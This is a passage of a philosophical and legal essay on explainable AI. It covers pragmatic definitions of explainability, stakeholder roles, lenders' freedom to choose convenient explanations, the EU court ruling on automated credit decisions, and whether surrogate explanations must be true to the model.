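2. What inferences must they be able to draw to achieve that purpose?
3. What information do they need in order to draw those inferences competently?
4. Who is supposed to give it to them?

The refused loan applicant has an income of 40, a debt ratio of 45 and one missed payment. The applicant is the audience, and the purpose is to get a loan next time. If the applicant only wants to dispute the missed payment, they need to infer that a correction would reverse the refusal, and one sentence from the lender is enough. But another applicant in the same position might be able to raise their income to 44 and lower their debt ratio to 40. The three single changes in the earlier table suggest that neither step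 is enough alone, and they don't show what both would do together. With the formula, the applicant can calculate that both steps give 1.0 + 2.2 − 2.4 − 0.8 = 0, which is just enough for approval. The refusal is therefore less explainable to this applicant if the lender gives only the three counterfactuals, although all of them are true.

The definition covers more than explanations in the usual sense. A developer might make a system more explainable by simplifying the model, and a hospital might do so by training its staff. Nyrup and Robinson do not claim that all the information an audience needs is an explanation of the system, or assume that more information is always the remedy.

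### Five obstacles

Nyrup and Robinson distinguish five things that can stop an audience from drawing the inferences it needs:

- **Secrecy.** The explainer may be unwilling to share the information or may not have permission to, for example because the formula is a trade secret.
- **Technical literacy.** The audience may not know the mathematics or the vocabulary, such as what it means to "optimise" a model for a goal.
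- **Complexity.** The audience may follow every step and still have too much to reason with. When thousands of inputs interact, there may be no simple rule for whether raising one of them makes a decision more or less likely.
- **Semantic mapping.** The audience may be unable to relate what goes on in the model to anything they recognise in the world.
- **Domain knowledge.** The audience may know what the model's inputs stand for but too little about that part of the world to draw the inferences.

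Semantic mapping and domain knowledge are easy to confuse. Nyrup and Robinson distinguish them using an imaginary system that predicts traffic jams from a city's camera images. Its engineers have extracted a simple rule that the more activity there is in a set of pixels, F, the more likely a jam becomes at a junction called J58.

Suppose F is a scattering of pixels from several cameras. The rule is simple and nobody has hidden it, but it lacks semantic mapping because F doesn't correspond to any concept we use to think about traffic. The rule therefore doesn't help us understand why the predictions come true.

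Now suppose F is the part of one camera's picture that shows the turn-off onto R15, a main road to J58. We can then tell that the system is monitoring cars on their way to J58. We can also infer something new, for instance that its predictions may become unreliable if roadworks divert traffic from R15.

Finally, suppose F shows a car park in another part of the city. We know exactly what F depicts, so the semantic mapping is good. But we don't know why activity in that car park should come before a jam at J58, so we can't say what might break the connection. We lack domain knowledge, which a closer study of the model would not supply.

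### Predicting who will recover consciousness

Nyrup and Robinson then apply the definition to a real model. In 2018, Ming Song and colleagues published a system that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury will recover within twelve months. It uses brain scans and a few clinical details to produce a score on a 23-point scale and a yes-or-no prediction. On external validation data, which included patients from a second hospital in Guangzhou, 88 per cent of its predictions were right. Eight patients in the validation data regained consciousness although doctors had given them a score below 7, the legal threshold at which a family could withdraw life support. The system had predicted recovery for seven of them. The military hospital in Beijing where the research took place used the system in its daily work.

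Song and colleagues call the model interpretable, and by most standards it is. Its complexity is low because it is a linear function of nine features, so anyone can see how much each contributes. Its semantic mapping is good because the features are things neuroscientists already study, such as the patient's age, the cause of the injury and the activity of particular brain areas, some of which had figured in earlier research on consciousness. The developers could hardly have made the model more readable, so if it is still hard to explain for some purposes, its form is not the reason.

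Nyrup and Robinson find the model highly explainable for researchers who want to build on its results. A neuroscientist can read off the correlations in the model and compare them with earlier findings, such as a study that reported negative connections between two brain networks only in healthy people and in patients who recovered. Gaps in domain knowledge do little harm, because researchers can investigate them later. Requiring every feature to fit existing theory could even hinder their work, since many researchers use machine learning to find unexpected correlations.

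A physician deciding whether to use the model at a new hospital, however, has to infer whether its correlations will hold for the new patients, which requires knowing what produces them. In Nyrup and Robinson's example, these patients differ from the old ones in age, income and other respects, and the physician must either start now or wait for costly new tests. One of the most important predictors is activity in the default mode network, a group of brain areas whose function is disputed. Studies have linked this activity to childhood poverty, meditation, depression, antidepressants, inflammation and Alzheimer's disease. If any of these is more common at the new hospital, the predictions could go wrong, perhaps only for some groups of patients while the overall accuracy stays the same. The physician can list such risks but cannot tell how serious they are. The model is therefore only partly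 explainable for this purpose, because too little is known about the brain.

In practice, the hospital should collect the data and test the model on its own patients. Nyrup and Robinson set this option aside to see how far explanation alone can go. But their example is useful against the idea that a readable model solves the problem of opacity, because the physician knows the whole formula and still can't tell whether to rely on it.

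A physician who already uses the model must combine its predictions with other evidence. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a blood test for an enzyme that is also associated with recovery. One patient has a predicted score of 18 but no enzyme, and another has a score of 13 and the enzyme. To decide who should have priority for treatment, the physician needs to know whether the score and the enzyme are independent signs.

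Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose a patient has a 25 per cent chance of recovery before any tests, or odds of 1 to 3. A positive prediction is four times as common among patients who recover as among those who don't, and a positive blood test is three times as common. The prediction raises the odds to 4 to 3, or about 57 per cent. If the blood test is independent of the prediction within both groups, a positive result triples the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. But if the brain activity that the model measures also produces the enzyme, so that every patient with a positive prediction has it, the blood test adds no information and the chance stays at 57 per cent.

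Researchers could measure how strongly any two tests are related, but with many kinds of evidence there would be too many combinations to measure. Knowledge of the biology would let physicians judge which signs are likely to overlap, but that knowledge is largely missing. Nyrup and Robinson add that physicians need practical experience of working with the model, which no written explanation can replace. They cite Mark Sendak and colleagues, who introduced a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its users wanted to know what data the tool used, how its developers had validated it and what decisions it was meant to support. They did not ask what had caused the sepsis, because the treatment was the same whatever the cause. Two specially trained nurses watched the tool's output and translated it into advice for the doctors.

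### A horoscope for the relatives

Bad purposes are a challenge for any account that ties good explanations to purposes. Nyrup and Robinson adapt a case from Kitcher and Salmon's astrology objection. An AI system predicts that a patient will not come out of a coma, and the relatives ask why. They believe in astrology, and the only purpose in this context is for them to be able to tell a coherent story about the illness, whether or not it is true. A description of how the stars affected the patient would help them do so. Nyrup and Robinson accept that it is therefore a good explanation according to the definition.

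Nyrup and Robinson reply that such contexts are rare. People in a hospital nearly always want the story to be at least roughly true, and then the horoscope is no use. They compare "good explanation" with "big". A length of 18 centimetres is big for an insect and very small for a human being, but once we know the standard, whether something is big is a matter of fact. Anyone who objects to the horoscope can object to the purpose instead. Giving relatives only a coherent story is paternalistic and may be manipulative, and medical ethics generally requires doctors to be truthful. Nyrup and Robinson think this criticism is stronger than denying that a horoscope could ever explain anything. They also want to leave room for the view that a meaningful story may sometimes matter more than accuracy to a dying patient.

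The reply shows that the definition would seldom mislead a hospital, but it is less convincing on whether the relatives now understand the prediction. Standards for "big" vary, but they all measure size, and standards for understanding should likewise all measure understanding. When the only purpose is a coherent story, the horoscope needn't have any connection with the patient or the model. The relatives can draw new inferences from it, but these are false, and it's hard to say what the relatives have understood about either the patient or the model.

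Nyrup and Robinson could avoid this result by counting only inferences that are at least approximately correct. They object that this would not settle an argument with an astrologer, who thinks that astrology is true. They are right, but the definition doesn't have to settle that argument. With the restriction, we could say that the horoscope comforted the relatives without explaining anything, and still argue about whether comfort was the right aim. Potochnik already includes a similar restriction, since she requires an explanation to depict what is responsible for the outcome as well as to suit its audience.

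### Explanation as interaction

In the 2022 definition, information goes only from the explainer to the audience. In *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) revise this definition and treat explanation as interaction. They draw on Activity Theory, which analyses what people do in terms of their goals, tools and setting, and on research into AI literacy (teaching people to use AI in an informed way). They apply the revised framework to feature attribution, interface design and AI lessons in a classroom. In their view, the quality of an explanation depends on both its faithfulness and how well it fits the participants' goals, tools and circumstances.

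The sepsis nurses fit this account better than the earlier one, since they learned what the doctors needed by working with them. Interaction also helps with the unstated contrasts that Besch and Gerstenberg studied. An applicant who gets the wrong answer to "why?" can say that the question was about the neighbour. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) similarly argues for studying AI explanations as conversations, now that language models can produce fluent ones, but it proposes research and doesn't test whether conversation helps.

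A tool built on Achinstein's theory provides some earlier evidence on interactive explanations. Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *From Philosophy to Interfaces*, copied a credit-approval demonstration by IBM in which a bank's neural network refuses a loan to a customer called John. The original page shows John a fixed text about the factors that led to the refusal. They made the terms in this text clickable, so that a click opens an overview of the term, arranged as answers to the questions why, what for, how, who, where, when and what. Their software compiled the overviews from about sixty web pages on credit and on IBM's system. A program can't easily have Achinstein's intention to produce understanding, so they replaced this intention with answering questions that the user hasn't asked but is likely to have.

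They recruited 103 people online and kept 97. Of these, 48 used the original page and 49 used the interactive one. They report discarding three people for careless answers and do not account for the other three. Everyone answered seven questions, including what an inquiry is in this context and how an account can become delinquent. Those with the original page were allowed to search the web.

| Measure | Result with the interactive version | One-sided p-value |
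|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | More | 0.036 |
| Satisfaction | Lower, but not significantly | 0.245 |
| Time taken | Longer, but not significantly | 0.125 |
| Rating as cumbersome | Higher | 0.004 |

The gain in correct answers is modest. The published test statistic (U = 931) implies that a randomly chosen user of the interactive page would do better than a randomly chosen user of the original about 60 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Sovrano and Vitali had predicted the direction of the difference and used a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The median time was also about two minutes longer for users of the interactive page.

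The study is weak evidence for Achinstein's theory in particular. The interactive page put relevant material one click away, which should help people find answers under any theory of explanation. The seven questions also have little to do with John's purpose. They cover credit terms, the bank's decision and the technology behind it, but not what John should change to get the loan, which is the first thing to test by Nyrup and Robinson's standard.

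In the follow-up study, with more than 60 participants, Sovrano and Vitali compared three ways of explaining a credit-approval system and a predictor of heart disease. One tool presented all the information at once, another answered only "how" and "why", and a third answered more kinds of question in advance and also let users type their own. They report that users gave significantly more correct answers as the tools answered more questions, and this time satisfaction tended to rise too. But because the third tool added two features to the second, comparing them can't show whether users benefited from the extra answers given in advance or from being able to ask their own questions.

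## Whose purposes count

Nyrup and Robinson ask anyone who calls a system explainable to name the audience and the purpose. XAI researchers had already begun to classify the possible audiences, or "stakeholders", who include anyone who builds, uses, checks or regulates an AI system, or is affected by its decisions.

### Six roles and four questions

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, distinguish six roles that people can have in relation to a machine learning system. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, adopts these roles and assigns a kind of question to each. The questions come from David Marr, who studied vision and held that a full explanation of a system that processes information must answer all of them:

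- **What** does the system do? The answer gives the output for each combination of inputs.
- **Why** does it do that? The answer relates the inputs and outputs to the world, for instance by showing that people with high risk scores really do default more often.
- **How** does it do it? The answer describes the steps between input and output.
- **Where** does this happen? The answer names the hardware that carries out the steps.

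| Role | Who has it when a bank lends money | Question, according to Zednik |
|---|---|---|
| Creators, who own or build the system | The bank or a software firm, and its engineers | How and where |
| Operators, who enter inputs and receive outputs | Staff who deal with customers | What |
| Executors, who make the decision | Senior staff who decide how to use the score | Why |
| Decision-subjects, whom the decision affects | The applicant | Why |
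| Data-subjects, whose records trained the system | Earlier applicants | Why |
| Examiners, who audit or investigate | The financial regulator or ombudsman | Why |

One person can have several roles. A driver with a route-planning app operates it, chooses the route and is affected by the result. Roles can also be hard to assign. Tomsett and colleagues debated whether the executor in a hospital is the doctor who recommends a treatment or the patient who accepts it.

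A person's role affects what information is useful to them. People whose records trained the system may never see its outputs, so explaining an output doesn't help them, but they may want to know how their data influence decisions about others. An examiner who investigates an old refusal needs the explanation as it stood at the time. The bank must therefore store its explanations or be able to reproduce them exactly, which can be expensive if the model keeps learning.

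Zednik uses "why" more narrowly than van Fraassen. For Zednik, answering a why-question means saying whether the system's behaviour matches some regularity in the world, and if so which one. Zednik illustrates this with a well-known story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network trained to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones in photographs. The friendly tanks all stood in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, so the network learned to recognise the weather instead. A list of its classifications would answer the what-question without revealing the problem. A commander deciding whether to fire needs the answer to the why-question, which is that the classifications match the weather. Zednik therefore thinks most stakeholders should look "out" at the environment and not inside the system.

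This assignment of questions doesn't suit every refused applicant. The applicant in the earlier example wanted to know whether raising their income to 44 thousand and lowering their debt ratio to 40 per cent would together be enough. That question is about which inputs produce which outputs, so in this scheme it belongs to the bank's staff. Zednik defends the restriction by arguing that applicants own their personal data, while the company owns the processes that manipulate it. But this argument is about what applicants are entitled to know, and it doesn't show that they have no use for the rest.

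### From information to what people want

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, start from what people want from AI systems, which they call desiderata. They sort stakeholders into users, developers, affected parties, deployers (who decide where to use a system) and regulators, and list 29 desiderata drawn from more than 100 publications. For instance, affected parties want fairness, developers want to find bugs, and deployers want people to accept the system. Most of these publications claimed, without testing it, that explanations help to satisfy a desideratum. Where a publication didn't specify which stakeholders have a desideratum, Langer and colleagues mostly relied on common sense to decide.

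In their model, a method provides explanatory information, the information improves someone's understanding, and that understanding helps satisfy the desideratum. The context affects both how well people understand the information and how much that understanding helps them. The model can help identify why an explanation failed. Suppose a lender adds attribution scores to its refusal letters and applicants still can't tell whether it treated them fairly. They may have misread the scores. Or they may have understood them, but scores for one refusal can't show how the lender treats other people. Clearer wording would help only in the first case.

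Langer and colleagues also distinguish two ways of satisfying a desideratum. A system satisfies the desire for fairness substantially if it is fair, and epistemically if the stakeholder can tell how fair it is. Explanations mainly help with the second. They can reveal that a lender's model is unfair, but someone still has to change the model to make it fair. For some desiderata, the two nearly coincide. For example, a doctor who understands a system's recommendation is thereby more able to make up their own mind about it.

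### Why roles are too coarse

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object that roles combine what people know with what they need, although the two vary independently. Doctors and patients may both count as "consumers" of a diagnostic model, but they need different explanations because their medical knowledge differs. People in different roles may also need the same thing. Developers want to find a model's errors, and activists may too, since the people who live with the errors are often better placed to notice them. Roles also hide how people change over time, as someone who has used a system for a year may need something different from a newcomer.

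Earlier writers had anticipated part of this objection. Tomsett and colleagues allow one person to hold several roles, Langer and colleagues remark that a novice developer may want different things from an expert, and Zednik mentions in a footnote that people in the same role can differ, but sets this aside. The objection that roles mix up knowledge and needs is more serious, because finer roles would not separate the two.

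Suresh and colleagues therefore describe knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge may be formal (theory from textbooks), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (lived experience and values). It may concern machine learning, the subject that the data describe, or the wider social setting. Needs have three levels:

- two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it;
- seven objectives, such as improving the model, learning about its subject and contesting a decision;
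- five tasks, such as judging whether a particular prediction is reliable or detecting discrimination.

The same task can serve several objectives. A doctor judges the reliability of a prediction to decide how far to follow it, and a patient's lawyer might do the same to contest the decision. In the loan case, an applicant may know nothing about machine learning but still know the one personal fact that matters, that they paid the phone bill on time. A scheme that classed this applicant as a "non-expert" would leave out this knowledge.

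They also say that an explanation of a loan refusal is incomplete unless it covers social background such as redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. This seems right for a campaigner who wants to change lending policy. But an applicant who only wants a clerical error corrected doesn't need that background, so whether an explanation is complete also depends on its purpose.

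The finer scheme is more accurate but leaves more for the designer to do. It does not assign objectives to people, so a bank that adopts it must find out what its own applicants know and want. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports something similar inside companies, where practitioners' idea of interpretability depended on their role and they negotiated it with other stakeholders as a project went on. Refused applicants seldom take part in such negotiations.

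### Who decides what an explanation is for

Most schemes define an explanation's purpose by what its audience wants. This default is sensible because designers otherwise tend to produce explanations that suit themselves. But people sometimes want things they shouldn't get. Langer and colleagues give the example of job applicants who ask why they scored badly on a selection test. An honest answer might let people game the test, which would make it useless. Langer and colleagues conclude that ethics and law must help decide which wants are justified.

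Conversely, people may not ask for something they ought to have. An applicant who doesn't know that the lender counts phone bills has no reason to ask whether its record of them is correct. If the lender's researchers asked applicants what they wanted from a refusal letter, many might say advice on how to get a loan next time, but that wouldn't justify leaving out everything else.

Nyrup and Robinson's definition instead starts from the purposes of whoever is assessing the system. Suppose a lender calls its model explainable because its letters tell applicants how to qualify next time. A consumer group replies that the model isn't explainable, because the letters don't let applicants check for errors or discrimination. Both may be right about what the letters let applicants do, but they disagree about what applicants should be able to do. Stating the purpose makes this disagreement clear.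 If we looked only at what applicants say they want, we might mistake this for a dispute about survey results.

However, the definition doesn't settle the dispute, because the lender can still assess its letters by its own purposes and be correct relative to them. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a system's owners will ultimately decide how explainable to make it for each role. Anyone who thinks the owners have chosen the wrong purpose needs a moral or legal argument.

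The two purposes in this dispute require different information. An applicant who wants to change the outcome next time, which researchers call recourse, needs to know which changes would be enough and which of these are feasible. An applicant who wants to contest the decision needs grounds for saying it was wrong. Learning that an income of 50 thousand would have secured the loan helps with recourse but gives no ground for complaint. If the lender counted a missed payment against an applicant who never missed one, that is a ground for complaint. Discrimination is harder to detect because a single refusal rarely reveals it, so the applicant, or someone acting for them, usually has to compare decisions about many people.

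### When the explainer has something to gain

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative contexts, where the people giving and receiving an explanation want the same thing, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. Their examples of cooperation are debugging, scientific research and, up to a point, medical diagnosis. Their main example of conflict is a refused loan, where the lender may prefer that applicants don't contest its decisions.

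Their argument runs as follows:

1. Applicants can use an explanation to contest a decision or do better next time only if it is true.
2. For a complicated opaque model, there is no unique true reason for a decision. Several methods give different explanations, and each is defensible.
3. The provider chooses the method and its settings, the model itself, and often the set of people with whom the method compares the applicant.
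4. In an adversarial context, the provider wants its decisions to be hard to contest.
5. So it can choose a defensible explanation that suits it, and no one can show that the choice was wrong.

Bordt and colleagues support the second and third steps with experiments on public data sets. They applied four attribution methods to one prediction by a model that used 12 facts about a person to predict their income. SHAP gave the first input a large share of the responsibility, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the largest share to the ninth. On a German credit data set with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every individual.

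The choice of model also affects the explanation. For two kinds of model trained on the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that held for one also held for the other, even though both models gave the person the same decision. In another test, on diabetes data, two models made the same prediction in 94 per cent of cases, yet their SHAP explanations could differ considerably for a patient who received the same prediction from both. A lender with two equally accurate models can therefore use the one whose explanations it prefers.

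In the simple loan model, a lender can do something similar without saying anything false. Compared with the average applicant, the refused applicant lost more on the debt ratio than on anything else. Suppose the lender instead compares the applicant with the average customer at its wealthiest branch, who has an income of 70, a debt ratio of 40, 0.5 missed payments and a score of 1.7. The gap in score is now 2.2, of which income accounts for 1.5, the missed payment for 0.4 and the debt ratio for only 0.3. The lender can now truthfully name income as the main reason. It can also truthfully tell the applicant that an income of 50 thousand would have been enough. An applicant who hears nothing else won't discover that the lender has recorded a missed payment in error.

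A pragmatist can question the second step, since the different explanations answer different questions. Once someone has chosen the question, as when the applicant asks about the neighbour who got the loan, there may be only one correct answer. But this reply helps applicants only if they, or someone on their side, can choose the question. It also leaves the lender free to choose between models, because each explanation may be true of the model it describes.

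The experiments show that providers have this freedom, but not how often lenders abuse it. The interests of lenders and applicants also partly overlap, since a bank earns money from applicants who become creditworthy. Bordt and colleagues note that an explainer who expects further exchanges has a reason to be accurate, because others may catch a false explanation and stop trusting the explainer. But someone who applies for one loan and never returns can't penalize the lender in this way.

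Bordt and colleagues advise examiners to test the decisions and ignore the explanations. An examiner needs to query the system just to check that an explanation is related to it, and with that access can test for discrimination directly by submitting invented applicants who differ in one respect. This is good advice for a regulator with the access and the staff. An individual applicant normally has only the letter, so depends on rules about what it must contain. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be less open to manipulation. Judging by the loan model, readability offers little protection if the lender keeps the formula secret.

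### When the law fixes the purpose

When the law requires an explanation, the explainer may not get to choose its purpose. In a case that reached the EU's highest court, a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her creditworthiness as too low. Dun & Bradstreet, the company behind the assessment, sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian court decided in 2019 that this did not enable her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce that decision, and a second Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

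The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. It also gives them a right to contest many such decisions. When Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022, lawyers still disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation.

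In February 2025 the Court ruled that it does. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over only an algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation.

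The Court's approach is closer to the pragmatist view than to Hempel's, because the Court asked what the recipient could understand and do. The Court also suggested that the person refused might need to know how different data would change the result. This conflicts with Zednik's assignment of questions, because that information answers a what-question.

The ruling limits the freedom that Bordt and colleagues describe but doesn't remove it. A company can no longer meet its duty with a vague remark about equal weighting, and it would break the law by describing a procedure it didn't apply. But if more than 100 changes to an applicant's data would each have reversed a refusal, the company still chooses which to mention. "You would have qualified with a higher income" could satisfy the Court's suggestion and still be useless for challenging the decision. The applicant could at least argue that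 such a letter fails its stated purpose, because it must also enable them to challenge the refusal.

The Court ruled that if a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied people access when a trade secret was at stake is therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

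The GDPR right applies only to fully automated decisions. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the Court held in 2023 that a credit score counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to give someone a contract. A loan officer's decision may fall outside the rule if the officer treats the score as one consideration among many.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of these cases, because it applies when a person or organisation makes a decision "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output. According to the text in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, which the affected person must consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure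 and of the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Unlike the Court, which specified what the recipient must be able to do with the explanation, Article 86 specifies what it must cover.

Applicants can't yet use Article 86. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date in the amended *Article 113* of the Act. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendment, reports that the rules for high-risk systems of this kind now start on 2 December 2027. When the European Commission proposed the delay, it explained in a presentation, published as the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so Article 86 has no practical effect before then.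 If that reasoning also holds for the final law, applicants will be able to use the right from 2 December 2027. Until then, refused applicants in the EU have to rely on the GDPR.

### One record for several questions

A lender that follows the role-based schemes might write one explanation for applicants, another for its analysts and a third for the regulator. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that owners could vary access by role, for example to protect other people's data or the company's intellectual property. But if each reader sees only their own version, none of them can notice that the lender has emphasised income in one and the debt ratio in another.

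*Explanation for Whom?* (2026) proposes an alternative called hospitable interpretability. The paper begins with a developer and a regulator who read the same attribution plot carefully and disagree about whether it explains anything. The usual measures of quality, such as faithfulness, concern how a plot relates to the model, but not how it relates to the question someone is asking. The paper proposes keeping one record of each decision, with a marked answer to each of several legitimate questions. The record shows where the answers diverge instead of merging them into a single verdict.

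For the refused loan, such a record might contain the following entries:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How did the applicant differ from the average applicant? | Mostly in the debt ratio, which accounts for 0.9 of the gap of 1.8 |
| Which single change would have secured the loan? | An income of 50 thousand, a debt ratio of about 36.6 per cent, or no missed payments |
| Would the refusal stand if the missed payment was an error? | No, the score would be 0.3 |
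| Did the formula use the applicant's sex or address? | No, it used only income, the debt ratio and missed payments |

The record would also show that these answers disagree about how much the missed payment matters. An applicant seeking advice on reapplying would then see a reason to check the lender's data. A regulator could see what the applicant had learned, and the lender could no longer show each of them only the answer that served its own interests.

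The proposal would make explanations longer. Potochnik argued that an explanation that combines answers for different audiences serves each audience worse than a separate one would, and the Court of Justice wants explanations to be concise. A lender could reduce this problem by answering the applicant's own question first and making the other answers easy to find. The conflict with secrecy is harder to resolve. An applicant who learns that either 10 thousand more in income or 8.4 points less debt would have been enough, and who knows that the formula simply adds its inputs, can work out the relative weights of income and debt.

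Someone also has to decide which questions are legitimate. If the lender decides, it can leave out the question about errors, just as it could previously leave out the missed payment. The Court's ruling gives applicants grounds to insist on at least that question, because they can't challenge a refusal without knowing which data the lender used.

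## Whether a useful explanation must be true to the model

A loan applicant who wants to challenge a refusal needs to know what the lender's model actually did. But if an explanation is good whenever it serves its purpose, a false one may be good when the purpose doesn't require the truth. Kim (2018), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, calls this a problem for every pragmatic theory. Kim asks why we shouldn't give cancer doctors a hypnotising explanation if the aim is only to make more of them trust an AI system's diagnoses.

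Kim's solution is to require that a good explanation enable its audience to say, and not just by luck, what would have happened if things had been different. It must also be "reasonably accurate" about the internal workings of the AI. Kim deliberately keeps this accuracy condition weak so that a teacher may show a small child a picture of humans descending from apes, even though Kim regards the picture as strictly false. Hempel was stricter and held that everything in an explanation must be true, a requirement philosophers call factivity. Pragmatists who relax factivity need to say how much falsehood they will accept and about what.

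### Páez's case for aiming at understanding

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that XAI can't satisfy factivity and should stop trying. His argument runs as follows:

1. A scientific explanation must be true. Otherwise we would have to say that Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the earth at the centre, explained the motions of the planets.
2. Finding a true explanation requires access to the inner workings of the thing, or to all the causes or probabilities that determine how it behaves.
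3. Opaque models such as deep neural networks block this access.
4. So nobody can explain their decisions in the scientific sense.
5. People can understand something through representations that are not strictly true. An underground map distorts distances and the position of the tunnels, but it helps passengers understand the network.
6. So XAI should aim at understanding instead of explanation.

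Although Páez reaches a pragmatist conclusion, he rejects van Fraassen's and Achinstein's theories because he thinks they lack any objectivity. He wants XAI to provide an objective understanding of the model, mainly through surrogate models. These should be as faithful to the original as possible, simple enough for their users, and presented with their limits made clear. Which surrogate suits users depends partly on their knowledge and the time they have, but a surrogate isn't good just because users are satisfied with it.

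The fifth step is controversial when the question is why something happened. Páez discusses the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's example of a man who believes that vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring. The man clearly doesn't understand why it burned down. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge and can understand why it fell, even though Newtonian physics is strictly false. Both examples are convincing, and they are compatible because the homeowner is wrong about the cause of the fire, whereas the error in Newtonian physics is far too small to matter for a bridge.

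### What people can read inside a model

The third step is weaker than it looks. Páez supports it by noting that developers introduce randomness when they train a network. In a later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, he adds that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, because many different sets of weights would predict equally well.

Neither point shows that the truth about a model can't be known. Randomness affects which weights training produces, but they are fixed once training ends, and Páez himself says in the later chapter that a trained network does not behave randomly. Anyone who has the file can print every weight and calculate every intermediate value for a given input. The existence of other networks that predict equally well is a problem for an outsider who sees only the predictions, but the owner knows which network is running.

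Páez has a better argument, which is that we couldn't interpret the weights even if we saw them all. The effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others, so we can't follow each input's influence separately. This is a problem of complexity. Mechanistic interpretability has reduced the problem somewhat by linking some parts of networks to recognisable concepts, but Barez and colleagues judge that its results are often incomplete.

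An incomplete explanation can still be true, because factivity forbids falsehoods but allows omissions. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, write that any explanation people can understand has to leave things out and is therefore "only approximately correct". But suppose a lender with an opaque model removes a missed payment from an applicant's record, runs the model again and gets an approval. It is then exactly true that the model would have approved the loan without the missed payment, and the lender established this without looking inside the model. Páez objects that such statements tell people how to change an output without telling them why it changes, and that trying out inputs gives only weak grounds for generalising. Both are fair objections to how much the statement explains, but they don't show that it is false.

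Nobody can give a short, general account of a large network that is true throughout, and this is all that remains of the third step. Developers and regulators often want a general account, so they may have to accept some falsehood. That doesn't justify including falsehoods in an applicant's refusal letter.

It is also unclear how much understanding surrogates provide. In the later chapter, Páez measures understanding by what people can do with a system. He cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which rule-based explanations helped people identify the factor that decided a system's advice, but did not help them predict its advice in new situations. Counterfactuals alone improved neither ability.

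### Felicitous falsehoods and the ideal gas

Páez takes the idea that falsehoods can help us understand from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who calls them "felicitous falsehoods". A review of her book *True Enough* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of astronomers, who may treat planets as points with mass but no size when they calculate orbits. Elgin calls such a model "true enough" if we don't go wrong by supposing that the real thing has the features the model displays. The same model may be true enough for one purpose and not for another. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* argues that even on Elgin's view, the falsehoods are valuable only as instruments and do not provide understanding by themselves. People choosing an explanation don't need to settle this dispute, since both sides would keep a simplification that helps.

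Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood of this kind an idealization, and their usual example is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. The van der Waals equation corrects both assumptions:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

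The constant a reflects the attraction between the molecules of a particular gas, and b reflects the space they occupy. For one mole of carbon dioxide in 25 litres at 300 kelvin, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 0.985 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation gives 0.981. In half a litre, the ideal gas law gives 49 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation gives 39. The assumption that molecules don't interact is equally false in both containers, but it matters only in the small one.

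Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends surrogates such as LIME by comparing them to the ideal gas law. Critics say that LIME merely rationalises the decision, because its linear formula computes something different from the original model and sometimes disagrees with it. Fleisher accepts both points about the formula but argues that it can still provide significant understanding. The ideal gas law also misdescribes how gases work and is sometimes wrong about their pressure, yet students learn something about gases from it.

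Fleisher names three signs that a falsehood is an idealization and not just a mistake:

- **It simplifies.** People could work through LIME's formula with pen and paper.
- **It flags what makes no difference.** The ideal gas law sets the interactions between molecules to zero, and LIME greys out the parts of a photograph that hardly affected the label.
- **It isolates one pattern.** Biologists who model food sharing among vampire bats may assume an infinite population that reproduces asexually, so that they can study the benefits of reciprocity alone. LIME ignores large changes to the input, because applicants are more likely to be able to make small ones.

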